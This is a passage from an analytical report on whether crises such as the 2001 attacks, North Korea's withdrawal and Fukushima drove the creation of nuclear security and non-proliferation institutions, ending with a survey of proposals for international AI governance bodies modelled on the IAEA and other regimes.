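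President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative on 31 May 2003, and eleven governments agreed on its principles that September. Participants commit to searching suspicious ships that fly their own flag or enter their ports, and to considering letting other participants board their ships at sea. They act only within existing national and international law, so the principles would not have allowed anyone to keep the *So San*'s cargo either.

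NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* says the boarding of the *So San* is widely thought to have triggered the initiative's launch. But the Bush administration had already called for better ways to stop such shipments in its 2002 strategy against weapons of mass destruction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. The White House published that strategy the same week as the boarding, too soon for the incident to have inspired it. The Nautilus Institute's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* traces the idea back through 2002, when officials were working out their response to the 2001 attacks, and possibly to the discoveries in Iraq.

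The attacks therefore probably explain the policy, and the *So San* explains why it took this form when it did. There is no sign of a draft from before September 2001. The case is also only loosely connected with terrorism, because the seller and the buyer of the missiles were both governments.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

A. Q. Khan, the engineer who had brought centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, later sold the technology to countries including Iran, North Korea and Libya. Middlemen bought parts from companies in several countries, had others made in a Malaysian workshop and shipped them through Dubai. In October 2003 Western officials had a Libya-bound ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

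The suppliers' rules had not stopped this trade, partly because they applied only to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Malaysia was not a member and had no comprehensive law on such exports.

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The resolution forbids every state to help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires every state to make it a crime for such groups to try. States must also guard and account for the relevant materials, and control exports and goods in transit. A Council committee collects reports on what each government has done, but it cannot punish anyone.

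The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* attributes the resolution to both the attacks and the Khan revelations. However, Bush asked for such a resolution in September 2003, a month before the seizure in Italy. The United States began circulating a draft among the Council's five permanent members in December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. Khan's public exposure therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, although American intelligence already knew something of his sales. The exposure came during the negotiations and probably made the draft harder to oppose.

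Nobody appears to have drafted a text like Resolution 1540 before September 2001, but the Council's response to the attacks set a precedent for its form. Resolution 1373, passed on 28 September, ordered all states to act against terrorism and its financing and to report on the steps they took.

### The objection to lawmaking by the Council

States normally take on new duties by joining a treaty. The Security Council can bind every UN member at once, but *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) argues that until 2001 the Council used its powers only in connection with particular conflicts. Resolution 1373 created duties not tied to one place or dispute, and Resolution 1540 did the same for weapons of mass destruction. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) notes that talk of the Council as a lawmaker broke sharply with the long-accepted view that the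 world has no legislature.

Critics object that a few governments made law for everyone else. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. In this case the five permanent members bargained for months before they opened the discussion to the ten elected members or the rest of the UN. All five have nuclear weapons, and the resolution does not limit their arsenals.

Asada (2007), in *WMD Terrorism and Security Council Resolution 1540*, defends the resolution mainly for its speed. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction dealt mostly with states, the terrorism treaties were piecemeal, and nothing guaranteed that a new treaty would be ready when a new kind of terrorism appeared. The nuclear terrorism convention supports his argument, since governments took seven years to agree on it and about a third of UN members have still not joined it. Resolution 1540, by contrast, bound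 every member seven months after Bush proposed it.

But the resolution could not make parliaments act as quickly. Malaysia, where Khan's network had its workshop, passed a comprehensive export control law only in 2010. Acting quickly also does not resolve the objection about consent, and Asada himself considers lawmaking by the Council legitimate only under certain conditions.

The legal scholar Wang finds that the Council learned from the criticism of Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided general lawmaking in the past decade. It has nevertheless kept the 1540 committee, which began with a two-year mandate and was extended in 2022 to November 2032.

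### A convention drafted in 1998

Russia submitted a draft treaty against nuclear terrorism to a UN committee in early 1998. According to NTI, Russia argued that the 1979 convention did too little to help governments stop an attack or deal with its consequences. Russian diplomats also presented the draft as the first anti-terrorism treaty designed to pre-empt the crime.

By October 1998 the negotiators had a complete text of 28 articles, which the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (1998) reproduces. The committee's final version, in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2005), has the same 28 articles, with one added paragraph and some small wording changes.

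Each party must make it a crime to possess radioactive material with intent to kill or cause serious damage, to use it for such purposes, or to attack a nuclear plant in a way that risks a release. Threats and attempts count as well. A government must prosecute or extradite any suspect it finds on its territory. Parties must also warn one another of planned attacks and return seized material to the state it came from.

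The long delay was over a paragraph in Article 4 that exempts most activities of armed forces. Many countries without nuclear weapons feared that this exemption would seem to make using such weapons lawful. At the General Assembly session that opened in September 2001, Mexico proposed a compromise clause stating that the convention does not address whether using nuclear weapons is legal. In June 2004 some delegations described the exemption as the only unresolved issue, but others still thought Mexico's clause did not go far enough, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2004).

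The committee adopted the text on 1 April 2005, after Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and the United States had withdrawn their own amendments. An Australian delegate credited those withdrawals with making consensus possible, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee Adopts Draft Nuclear Terrorism Convention* (2005). It is less clear why the five withdrew their amendments then. Resolution 1540, which had already required every state to outlaw some of the same conduct, and a UN summit due that September may both have helped.

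The 2001 attacks cannot explain the text of the nuclear terrorism convention, which was written three years earlier. The deadlock over the convention continued for three and a half years after the attacks. The convention entered into force in July 2007. The United States ratified it only in September 2015, as the hundredth state to do so, and Ecuador became the 127th party in 2025.

### The amendment on physical protection

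The IAEA's Board first discussed amending the 1979 convention in September 1997, according to NTI's *History and Development of CPPNM* (2022). Experts met from 1999, and in May 2001 they agreed on what an amendment should contain. It would cover civilian material in use, storage and transport within a country, and the sabotage of nuclear plants. It would also include principles such as surrounding a target with several layers of defence and giving the most dangerous material the strongest protection.

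The experts also listed what to leave out: reports to other countries, peer review, compulsory international oversight and all military material. In the late 1990s, American officials had pushed for ways to verify compliance, but many other governments found the idea unacceptable, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Vow to Update Nuclear Materials Pact*.

The text that governments adopted on 8 July 2005, printed in the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006), follows both lists. Each country must have laws, a regulator and a system for protecting its nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage, and must apply the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The draft still excluded verification in August 2002, although one might have expected the 2001 attacks to revive the American case for it.

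The drafting was also slow. Forty-three delegations met in Vienna in December 2001, when alarm about terrorism was close to its height, and left without an agreed draft. Wagner, in *IAEA Physical Protection Meeting Stalls*, quotes an expert who blamed reluctance in Belgium and, to a lesser degree, France and Britain. The former American negotiator George Bunn thought European governments feared the expense. A European official denied that these countries were blocking the talks.

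The longest dispute was again about armed forces. The draft exempted them, and some governments feared that this would let armies attack civilian nuclear plants with impunity. In January 2005 China proposed a compromise that helped end the deadlock. The final text keeps the exemption but adds that nothing in the convention authorises force against peaceful nuclear plants.

The amendment then needed ratification by two-thirds of the convention's parties. That number rose as more countries joined the convention, from 75 of 112 parties in 2005 to 102 of 152. The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years after its adoption. World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* reported that fifty parties had still not accepted it. In 2025 the IAEA was still holding workshops to persuade more governments to join.

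The exemption for armed forces became important in March 2022, when Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Both 2005 treaties leave the conduct of armed forces in a war to the law of armed conflict.

### The summits and the loss of attention

President Barack Obama promised a summit on nuclear security in April 2009, more than seven years after the attacks. When the summit's organiser arrived at the White House that August, he received a "thin file" on the idea, according to AFSA's *The Nuclear Security Summits*. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. They issued joint statements that were not legally binding. From 2012, smaller groups of countries also made group promises, which diplomats called gift baskets, on subjects such as insider threats and highly enriched uranium.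 All but three of the participants in 2016 joined at least one group promise or joint statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security* (2016).

The summits appear to have sped up ratification. Thirteen countries promised at Seoul to ratify the nuclear terrorism convention, and all but Malaysia and the Philippines have done so. According to NTI, 36 states joined the convention from 2012 to 2017, compared with ten in the next six years. Some slowing was inevitable as fewer states remained outside, but about 80 had still not joined at the end of 2017. The amendment on physical protection took effect five weeks after the last summit. The United States did not pass the law it needed to carry out both treaties until June 2015, almost fourteen years after the attacks.

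The organisers tried to maintain momentum. In 2016, 39 governments, Interpol and the United Nations agreed to set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials, according to the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2016). IAEA conferences, most recently in 2024, were supposed to give governments a regular place to announce new commitments. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Some Reflections on Nuclear Security Diplomacy* doubted that officials would get the same political support once leaders no longer had a summit at which to show results.

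Holgate (2025), in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, concluded that nuclear security was "in a phase of regression". She attributed this to newer risks, which had taken the attention of politicians and the public, and to the success of earlier work, which had made the problem seem less urgent. Holgate had organised the summits, so she may value them more highly than others would, but the slower pace of ratification is consistent with her conclusion.

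The Proliferation Security Initiative is harder to assess. NTI listed 112 participants when it stopped updating its profile of the initiative in April 2026. But the initiative has no treaty, organisation or permanent staff, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how often they stop a shipment.

### Answers to the five questions

The answers to the first four questions differ for each response.

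| Response | 1. Plan before the attacks? | 2. Time from attacks to text | 3. Who got the task? | 4. What was left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA security plan | Yes, a smaller one | 6 months | The existing agency | Secure funding, still missing |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | No | 2 years, or 9 months from the *So San* | A new informal group | Power to seize lawful cargo; UN sanctions covered North Korean missiles from 2006 |
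| Resolution 1540 | No | 2 years 7 months | A new committee of the Security Council | Penalties |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | Yes, nearly the whole text | 3 years 7 months | National police and courts | Acts of armed forces |
| Amendment on physical protection | Yes, an agreed list of contents | 3 years 10 months | National regulators | International checks, military material and acts of armed forces |
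| Nuclear security summits | No | More than 8 years | Temporary meetings, then a contact group | Binding promises |

On the fifth question, the evidence that the attacks were necessary is strongest for Resolution 1540. Nobody seems to have proposed anything like it earlier, and the Council had not made general law of this kind before September 2001. The attacks also contributed a good deal to the Proliferation Security Initiative, though the *So San* incident was a more immediate cause. Without the attacks, the IAEA would probably have had a smaller security programme. The nuclear security summits depended more on Obama's own priorities than on any recent event.

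Governments would probably have agreed on both treaties without the attacks, and perhaps just as soon. They were already negotiating, and the attacks did not settle the disputes that were delaying agreement. This fits rational design better than a policy window, which should have produced agreement while alarm over the attacks was still high.

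## Nuclear bodies built without a shock, and shocks that built nothing

People remember India's test, Chernobyl, Iraq and the 2001 attacks as founding moments partly because new rules followed them. Such a list leaves out shocks that governments let pass and institutions that they built in quiet periods, so it would look the same even if shocks made no difference.

Suppose new rules followed four of twenty shocks within two years, and also appeared in four of twenty quiet two-year periods. The rate is one in five either way, so the shocks did not make new rules more likely. A historian who studied only the four cases where rules followed a shock could still mistakenly credit the shocks.

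A search for precedents can easily introduce selection bias by including only institutions that were built. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international arrangements, including the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention, all of which came into existence. That sample suits the paper's purpose, which is to learn how such arrangements work and how states break them, but it cannot show what brings an agreement about. That requires comparing the four main cases with nuclear bodies that had no obvious shock behind them, and with shocks after which governments did little.

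### The Baruch Plan

The American atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were the first and greatest nuclear shock. Within a year, the United States proposed putting nuclear energy under an international authority, but the proposal failed.

Some proposals for controlling nuclear technology predated the bombing. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to open talks with the Soviet Union on international control. That September, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, suggested inspections by an international organisation.

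The most detailed design was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote. The report argued that inspection alone would not be enough and proposed an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could serve a weapons programme, and license and inspect the power stations that governments kept. The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, so that its staff could recognise a threat. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The design was deliberate, but it gave nearly every function to one body.

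President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it harsher. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment that the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States gave up little until later. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

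Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. But they also argue that a disruptive technology and a sense of crisis can make governments take up ideas that would normally seem naive. Hiroshima led Washington to seriously consider giving up its monopoly, but it did not make the two rivals trust each other enough to sign an agreement.

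The plan also rested on two technical mistakes. Its drafters thought uranium ore was rare enough for one body to control, and that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that uranium had turned out to be much more abundant by the 1950s, and that such denaturing is impossible. If governments had adopted the plan, they would probably have had to redesign much of it within ten years.

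### The IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Hiroshima is one of two earlier events that might count as the shock behind his proposal, but Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it "too simple" to say that the bombing convinced leaders they must stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several people involved thought the spread could not be stopped, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

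The other candidate is the Soviet Union's first thermonuclear test, four months before the speech. Eisenhower at first planned to speak about the danger of nuclear war, but over months of drafting the emphasis moved towards peaceful uses. According to the IAEA, the idea of an agency came late and from Eisenhower himself. The test may have prompted the speech, but it exposed no gap that an agency for sharing civilian technology would fill.

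Röhrlich gives other motives. The proposal let Washington present nuclear technology as legitimate despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military side, and claim leadership in writing the rules. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Soviet leaders were sceptical but joined the negotiations because they did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy. They also supported India and other developing countries that opposed safeguards.

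Twelve governments, including both superpowers, presented a draft statute for the International Atomic Energy Agency to a conference in New York. Delegates approved it on 23 October 1956, the day an uprising against Soviet control began in Hungary. The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) notes that governments managed to found the agency despite the crises over Hungary and the Suez Canal. The statute came into force in July 1957.

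This history fits rational design fairly well, because governments spent almost three years bargaining over what the agency should do, but they predicted poorly what it would become. According to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*, the negotiators discussed roles that the agency never fully received, such as custody of nuclear materials, and neglected nuclear terrorism. Summerscales describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority proposed in 1946, so the failed plan was of some use.

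### Euratom and the Suez Crisis

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, to develop nuclear power together. It also inspects their civil nuclear material. Of all the nuclear organisations with their own treaty and staff, it is the one that most plausibly came from a shock.

The six governments had agreed at Messina, Sicily, in June 1955 to explore the idea of Euratom. CVCE's *The issues surrounding the establishment of Euratom* records that the philosopher Raymond Aron was already writing about the obstacles in the French newspaper *Le Figaro* in January 1956. France gave Euratom priority over the common market, which the six were negotiating at the same time, but Germany was less accommodating about Euratom.

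Then Egypt took control of the Suez Canal, and in the autumn of 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked. Oil supplies to Europe fell sharply. According to CVCE's *The failure of Euratom*, France then made concessions on the common market and Germany became more willing to compromise on Euratom. The six signed the treaty on 25 March 1957, about five months after the attack.

Kingdon's policy window describes this well, since a plan existed, governments were stuck, and an alarming event helped them reach agreement. But the event exposed Europe's dependence on Middle Eastern oil, not a flaw in nuclear rules. The two sides might also have exchanged concessions without it, because each wanted something the other could give. The six had asked three experts how far nuclear power could replace oil, but the experts reported only in May 1957, after the treaty was signed.

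### The Irish resolutions and the NPT

The NPT's central bargain predates the nuclear test most often linked to it. In October 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed at the United Nations that nuclear powers stop supplying the weapons to other countries and that those countries agree not to make them. He found so little support that he withdrew the draft and asked only for a vote on whether more nuclear states would endanger peace. Thirty-seven countries voted yes and 44 abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*.

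Aiken was responding to a policy more than to an event. *Fighting Proliferation* traces the first calls for a treaty to worry about American nuclear arrangements. The United States was offering to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, partly to reassure them after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Sputnik could be called the shock only through several intermediate steps, and almost any policy can be linked to some alarming event that far back.

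NATO governments resisted Aiken's idea because it threatened those plans. He tried again each year, and after John F. Kennedy replaced Eisenhower in 1961, Washington overcame its allies' objections. That December, the General Assembly adopted without opposition an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. In March 1963, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s (Kimball 2018, *The NPT at 50*).

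China tested its first bomb in October 1964. It was much poorer than the earlier nuclear powers, so its success suggested that many other countries could follow. President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former defence official, to study the problem. Gavin argues in *Blasts from the Past* that its recommendations helped transform American policy and prepare the way for the treaty. According to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020), the Soviet Union now had reason to fear several nuclear-armed neighbours, while the United States feared that nuclear-armed allies might drag it into a war.

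The two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967. The General Assembly endorsed the final text in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, three years and eight months after China's test. The test probably explains why Washington was ready to give up sharing weapons with its allies. It does not explain the bargain itself, which Aiken had described six years earlier. The treaty created no new organisation, because the negotiators gave inspection to the IAEA.

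### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil each ran nuclear plants outside international inspection in the 1970s and 1980s, and neither belonged to the NPT. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which they inspect each other.

Outsiders had suggested something similar long before. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, describes a West German proposal of 1974 for a regional inspection body called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom. West Germany hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors and needed to reassure other governments after India's nuclear test that May. Brazil was not convinced. In 1977 the US congressman Paul Findley suggested that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants. Argentina liked the idea, partly because it might ease a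 dispute with Canada, which had tightened its export rules after India's test, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative.

India's test therefore prompted two early proposals, but neither succeeded. Relations between Argentina and Brazil then improved. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. In 1980 their military presidents signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation, which led to meetings between technical experts, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and both armies came to see a threat from outside the region as more likely than a war with each other. Civilian governments then replaced the generals, in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985.

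The Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust* follows the negotiations through diplomatic papers. Argentina proposed mutual safeguards in May 1985, but Brazil preferred a working group. That October a Brazilian air force plane flew twice over Argentina's uninspected enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The next year a newspaper revealed shafts at Serra do Cachimbo in the Amazon, apparently dug for a Brazilian nuclear test. Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, responded by inviting his Brazilian counterpart to tour Pilcaniyeu, and Brazil later returned the invitation.

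The visits began in July 1987, and in November 1990 the two countries' new presidents agreed on a common accounting system with mutual inspections. They signed the agreement that created the agency on 18 July 1991, and it came into force that December, according to ABACC.

The Falklands war is the nearest thing to a shock, but it ended nine years before the agency existed and revealed nothing about nuclear inspection. The flight and the shafts did reveal something about inspection, and they probably encouraged the visits. But they were minor scares in a negotiation that Argentina had already begun, so this case supports gradual, deliberate design.

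### The test ban and the tests of 1998

The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests also came from long negotiation. Governments had discussed a complete ban since the late 1950s and agreed on a partial one in 1963. *The Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* (Siracusa, 2012) describes how American opponents stopped later attempts, while countries without nuclear weapons demanded a ban more insistently at each NPT review conference. After the Cold War the main testing states began to suspend their tests, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its organisation in Vienna has a monitoring network but is still provisional because the treaty has not entered into force.

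India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, less than two years later. The shock was at least as great as in 1974, since two hostile neighbours had shown that they had the bomb. On 6 June the UN Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to stop their weapons programmes and join the NPT and the test ban. Neither country has joined either treaty. The United States imposed sanctions but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year, and governments created no new body or rule.

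The difference from 1974 probably lies in what other governments could do in response. After 1974 the suppliers could tighten their own export rules. By 1998 they had largely done so, and the remaining task was to persuade two countries to give up weapons they considered vital.

### North Korea

North Korea, the only country ever to leave the NPT, announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. The announcement exposed a gap in the treaty that let a country acquire nuclear technology as a member, then give three months' notice and use what it had learned to build a bomb. The IAEA reported the matter to the Security Council in February, but the Council took no action.

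Several governments, including members of the European Union, wanted stronger consequences for leaving the NPT. They suggested, for example, that a departing country should remain responsible for earlier violations and return equipment it had imported for peaceful use. The treaty's 2005 review conference ended without substantive agreement. In 2009 the Security Council promised to address any future notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a departing state remains responsible for earlier violations. The treaty's withdrawal clause is unchanged.

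Talks among six countries took the place of a general rule. Kimball reports that North Korea promised in September 2005 to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT, but it tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council banned trade in weapons and related goods with North Korea and set up a committee to oversee the sanctions. The Council added a panel of experts in 2009, after a second test. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and eleven governments formed an informal monitoring team that October.

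The Council could respond quickly in 2006 without a plan for a new institution because it already had the power to impose sanctions. The response also dealt with only one country. Changing the rule on withdrawal, which would bind all governments, has proved much harder.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. The disaster raised the question governments had put off in 1986, whether reactor safety standards should be binding.

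At a conference in Vienna that June, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, proposed that international teams check a randomly chosen tenth of the world's reactors over three years. The action plan that governments approved in September kept reviews voluntary. Germany and some other countries thought the plan too weak, while the United States, China and India, among others, preferred to leave oversight to national regulators.

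Switzerland tried a second route in 2013, proposing an amendment to the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Countries would have had to design new plants to avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land in an accident, and to apply the same objective when improving old ones. The United States and Russia opposed it. Amending the convention would have required a new round of ratifications, and rebuilding old reactors is expensive. In February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It keeps the objective for new plants but calls only for "reasonably practicable" improvements to existing ones.

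The European Union went further because it already had a body that could make law. In 2014 its governments used the Euratom treaty to adopt a binding objective much like Switzerland's and to require joint reviews of a chosen safety topic at least every six years. The same accident led to advice rather than law elsewhere.

### All the cases together

The table puts the four main cases beside the others. Where several measures followed one shock, the times give the range.

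| Case | 1. Earlier plan? | 2. Time from shock to text | 3. Who got the task? | 4. What was left out, and was it filled? | 5. Did it need the shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's test, 1974 | Yes, for supplier talks | 18 months | New informal group | Full-scope safeguards and dual-use goods, added in 1992 | Talks probably not; a lasting group perhaps |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, as voluntary advice | 5 months | IAEA | Safety standards, partly filled in 1994 | Very probably |
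| Iraq, 1991 | For export rules; little for inspections | 7 months to 6 years | IAEA and suppliers' group | A duty to accept the Additional Protocol, still missing | Mostly yes for inspections, less so for export rules |
| 2001 attacks | For two treaties and a smaller IAEA programme | 6 months to almost 4 years | IAEA, Council committee, new informal group, national authorities | International checks on security, still missing | Yes for Resolution 1540, no for the treaties |
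| Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan, 1945–46 | Outlines from 1944 | No agreement | Nobody; the plan named a new authority | Everything; the IAEA took on some functions in 1957 | Probably yes for the proposal |
| IAEA, 1957 | Partly, the Baruch Plan | No clear shock | New organisation | Nuclear terrorism, added later | No sign that it did |
| Euratom, 1957 | Yes, from 1955 | 5 months after the Suez attack | New organisation | Military material, still outside | Perhaps, to end a deadlock |
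| NPT, 1968 | Yes, from 1958 | 3 years 8 months after China's test | IAEA | Penalties, still missing | Perhaps, to change American policy |
| ABACC, 1991 | Yes, from 1974 | No clear shock | New organisation | A role for the IAEA, agreed in December 1991 | No |
| Test-ban organisation, 1996 | Yes, from the 1950s | No clear shock | New organisation, still provisional | Certainty of entry into force | No |
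| Indian and Pakistani tests, 1998 | Existing treaties only | 4 weeks, to a Council resolution | Nobody | A way to bind both countries, still missing | No new rule to explain |
| North Korea, 2003 and 2006 | None for withdrawal | 5 days from the test to sanctions | Council committee | Limits on withdrawal, still missing | Yes for the sanctions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Ideas from 1986 | 6 months to almost 4 years | IAEA | Binding standards, adopted only in the EU | Yes for the action plan |

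Eight rows begin with a nuclear shock, counting North Korea's withdrawal and first test as one. None of these shocks led governments to found a wholly new formal organisation with its own treaty and staff. Six led to added work for an existing body or an informal group, and some of those groups were new. Hiroshima and the 1998 tests had no lasting result of either kind. The only new formal organisation that followed any of the eight shocks was WANO, which plant operators founded after Chernobyl.

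A more generous count would add the Suez Crisis and China's test. One of the ten shocks would then count as leading to a new organisation, Euratom, and seven as adding to the work of an existing body or an informal group.

Of the four formal organisations in the table (the IAEA, Euratom, ABACC and the test-ban body), only Euratom was founded soon after a shock that plausibly mattered. But nobody designed the four as parts of one system. Siracusa describes the regime as the product of separate agreements, each on a specific issue, which the superpowers assembled "in piecemeal fashion". The Baruch Plan was the one attempt to settle everything at once. This history gives some support to the idea that the regime accumulated gradually, and much less to the idea that shocks drove all of it.

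### How much so few cases can show

Eight shocks are too few to estimate how often a shock produces a new organisation. Even if each had a one-in-five chance of producing one, there would be about a 17% chance that none of the eight did (0.8⁸).

The cases also influenced one another. Once the IAEA existed, governments facing a later shock could give the work to it, as Jupille and colleagues would expect. Governments founded no new organisation after any of the later shocks in the table, but this may be more because the agency already existed than because shocks don't lead to new institutions. Zaidi and Dafoe make a related point about the years after the war, which they treat as close to a single observation because one large disturbance could have changed the outcome.

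Deciding what counts as a shock also takes judgement, and other lists are possible. This list omits, for instance, the agency that oversees Latin America's 1967 treaty against nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis gave that treaty much of its urgency, so including the agency would raise the number of new organisations that followed a shock.

Large samples could help, but most statistical work on international organisations is about how long they last. More than a third of those created since 1815 no longer exist, and geopolitical conflict is strongly associated with their demise. Economic crises, by contrast, tend to make organisations more likely to survive, especially those with an economic mandate.

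The closest evidence on origins covers 1,200 international bodies, including the UN Environment Programme, that were created between 1945 and 2012 to get around blocked reforms elsewhere. They tended to appear when older organisations gained members who wanted different rules. That is a gradual pressure rather than a shock, although shocks may also have contributed. A direct test would compare how often governments create organisations after crises and in quiet years, but none of these figures come from such a comparison.

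## Proposals for AI: planning bodies by function or preparing for a crisis

Since 2020, researchers have proposed several sets of international bodies for AI, with tasks such as setting standards or inspecting data centres. More recently, some researchers have argued that governments will not build strong institutions until something goes badly wrong, so it is better to prepare for that moment. Both groups cite nuclear history, but more often for what its institutions do than for how governments came to accept them.

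### What AI scholars take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She found them by searching academic databases and the web by keyword, and by checking the reference lists of works she had already selected. The 43 works cover the early history of the bomb, rivalry between great powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

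Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because neither would survive. In their version, states deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that AI developers cannot put off safety work until the last stage, because rivals would be close behind. Others cite the radical proposals of the 1940s to argue that equally bold ones for AI deserve discussion.

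Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. If a nuclear inspection method would fail for AI, finding that out is useful. This is a good defence of lessons about design but a weaker one of lessons about origins. The claim that shocks produce institutions is causal, so it applies to AI only if the same causes are at work there.

A few of the 43 works do consider what made agreement possible. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. They expect nothing comparable for AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. On this account, governments agreed because their interests had slowly changed, rather than because of a single shock.

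Hatz left out works that argue for extending existing agreements or laws to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. That was reasonable for a review of nuclear lessons, but anyone who treats the 43 works as typical will probably overestimate how much AI scholars favour new bodies. The omission also matters because governments built on an existing institution after most of the nuclear shocks, when they gave the IAEA more to do.

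### From one agency to several bodies

The IAEA is the most popular single model for governing AI. In spring 2023, three founders of the AI company OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence, with powers to audit, inspect and restrict. By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than people. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea.

Hatz lists the common objections. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the work, and the technology changes faster than institutions do. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Some critics add that governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas Hiroshima produced a unified response. This overstates the unity of 1946, when the two great powers agreed on the danger but not on how to control it.

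Several authors had already moved away from the idea of a single agency. Hatz cites several works, including Cihon and colleagues' 2020 comparison of AI with other fields, for the expectation that AI governance may become a regime complex. Ho and colleagues (2023) drew on several precedents and combined their functions. Trager and colleagues (2023) kept a central body, the International AI Organisation, but changed its task. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that it would certify whole countries, while an agency like the IAEA would check individual companies and data centres. The proposed organisation is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

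Ratings could also bring states into AI governance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, rates each country's laws, and banks then reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. The task force did not need every country's consent at the start, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024) suggests a similar rating for AI, so that companies would avoid countries with lax rules.

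Their paper, for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, also has the most detailed division by function. They name four functions and test the usual model for each:

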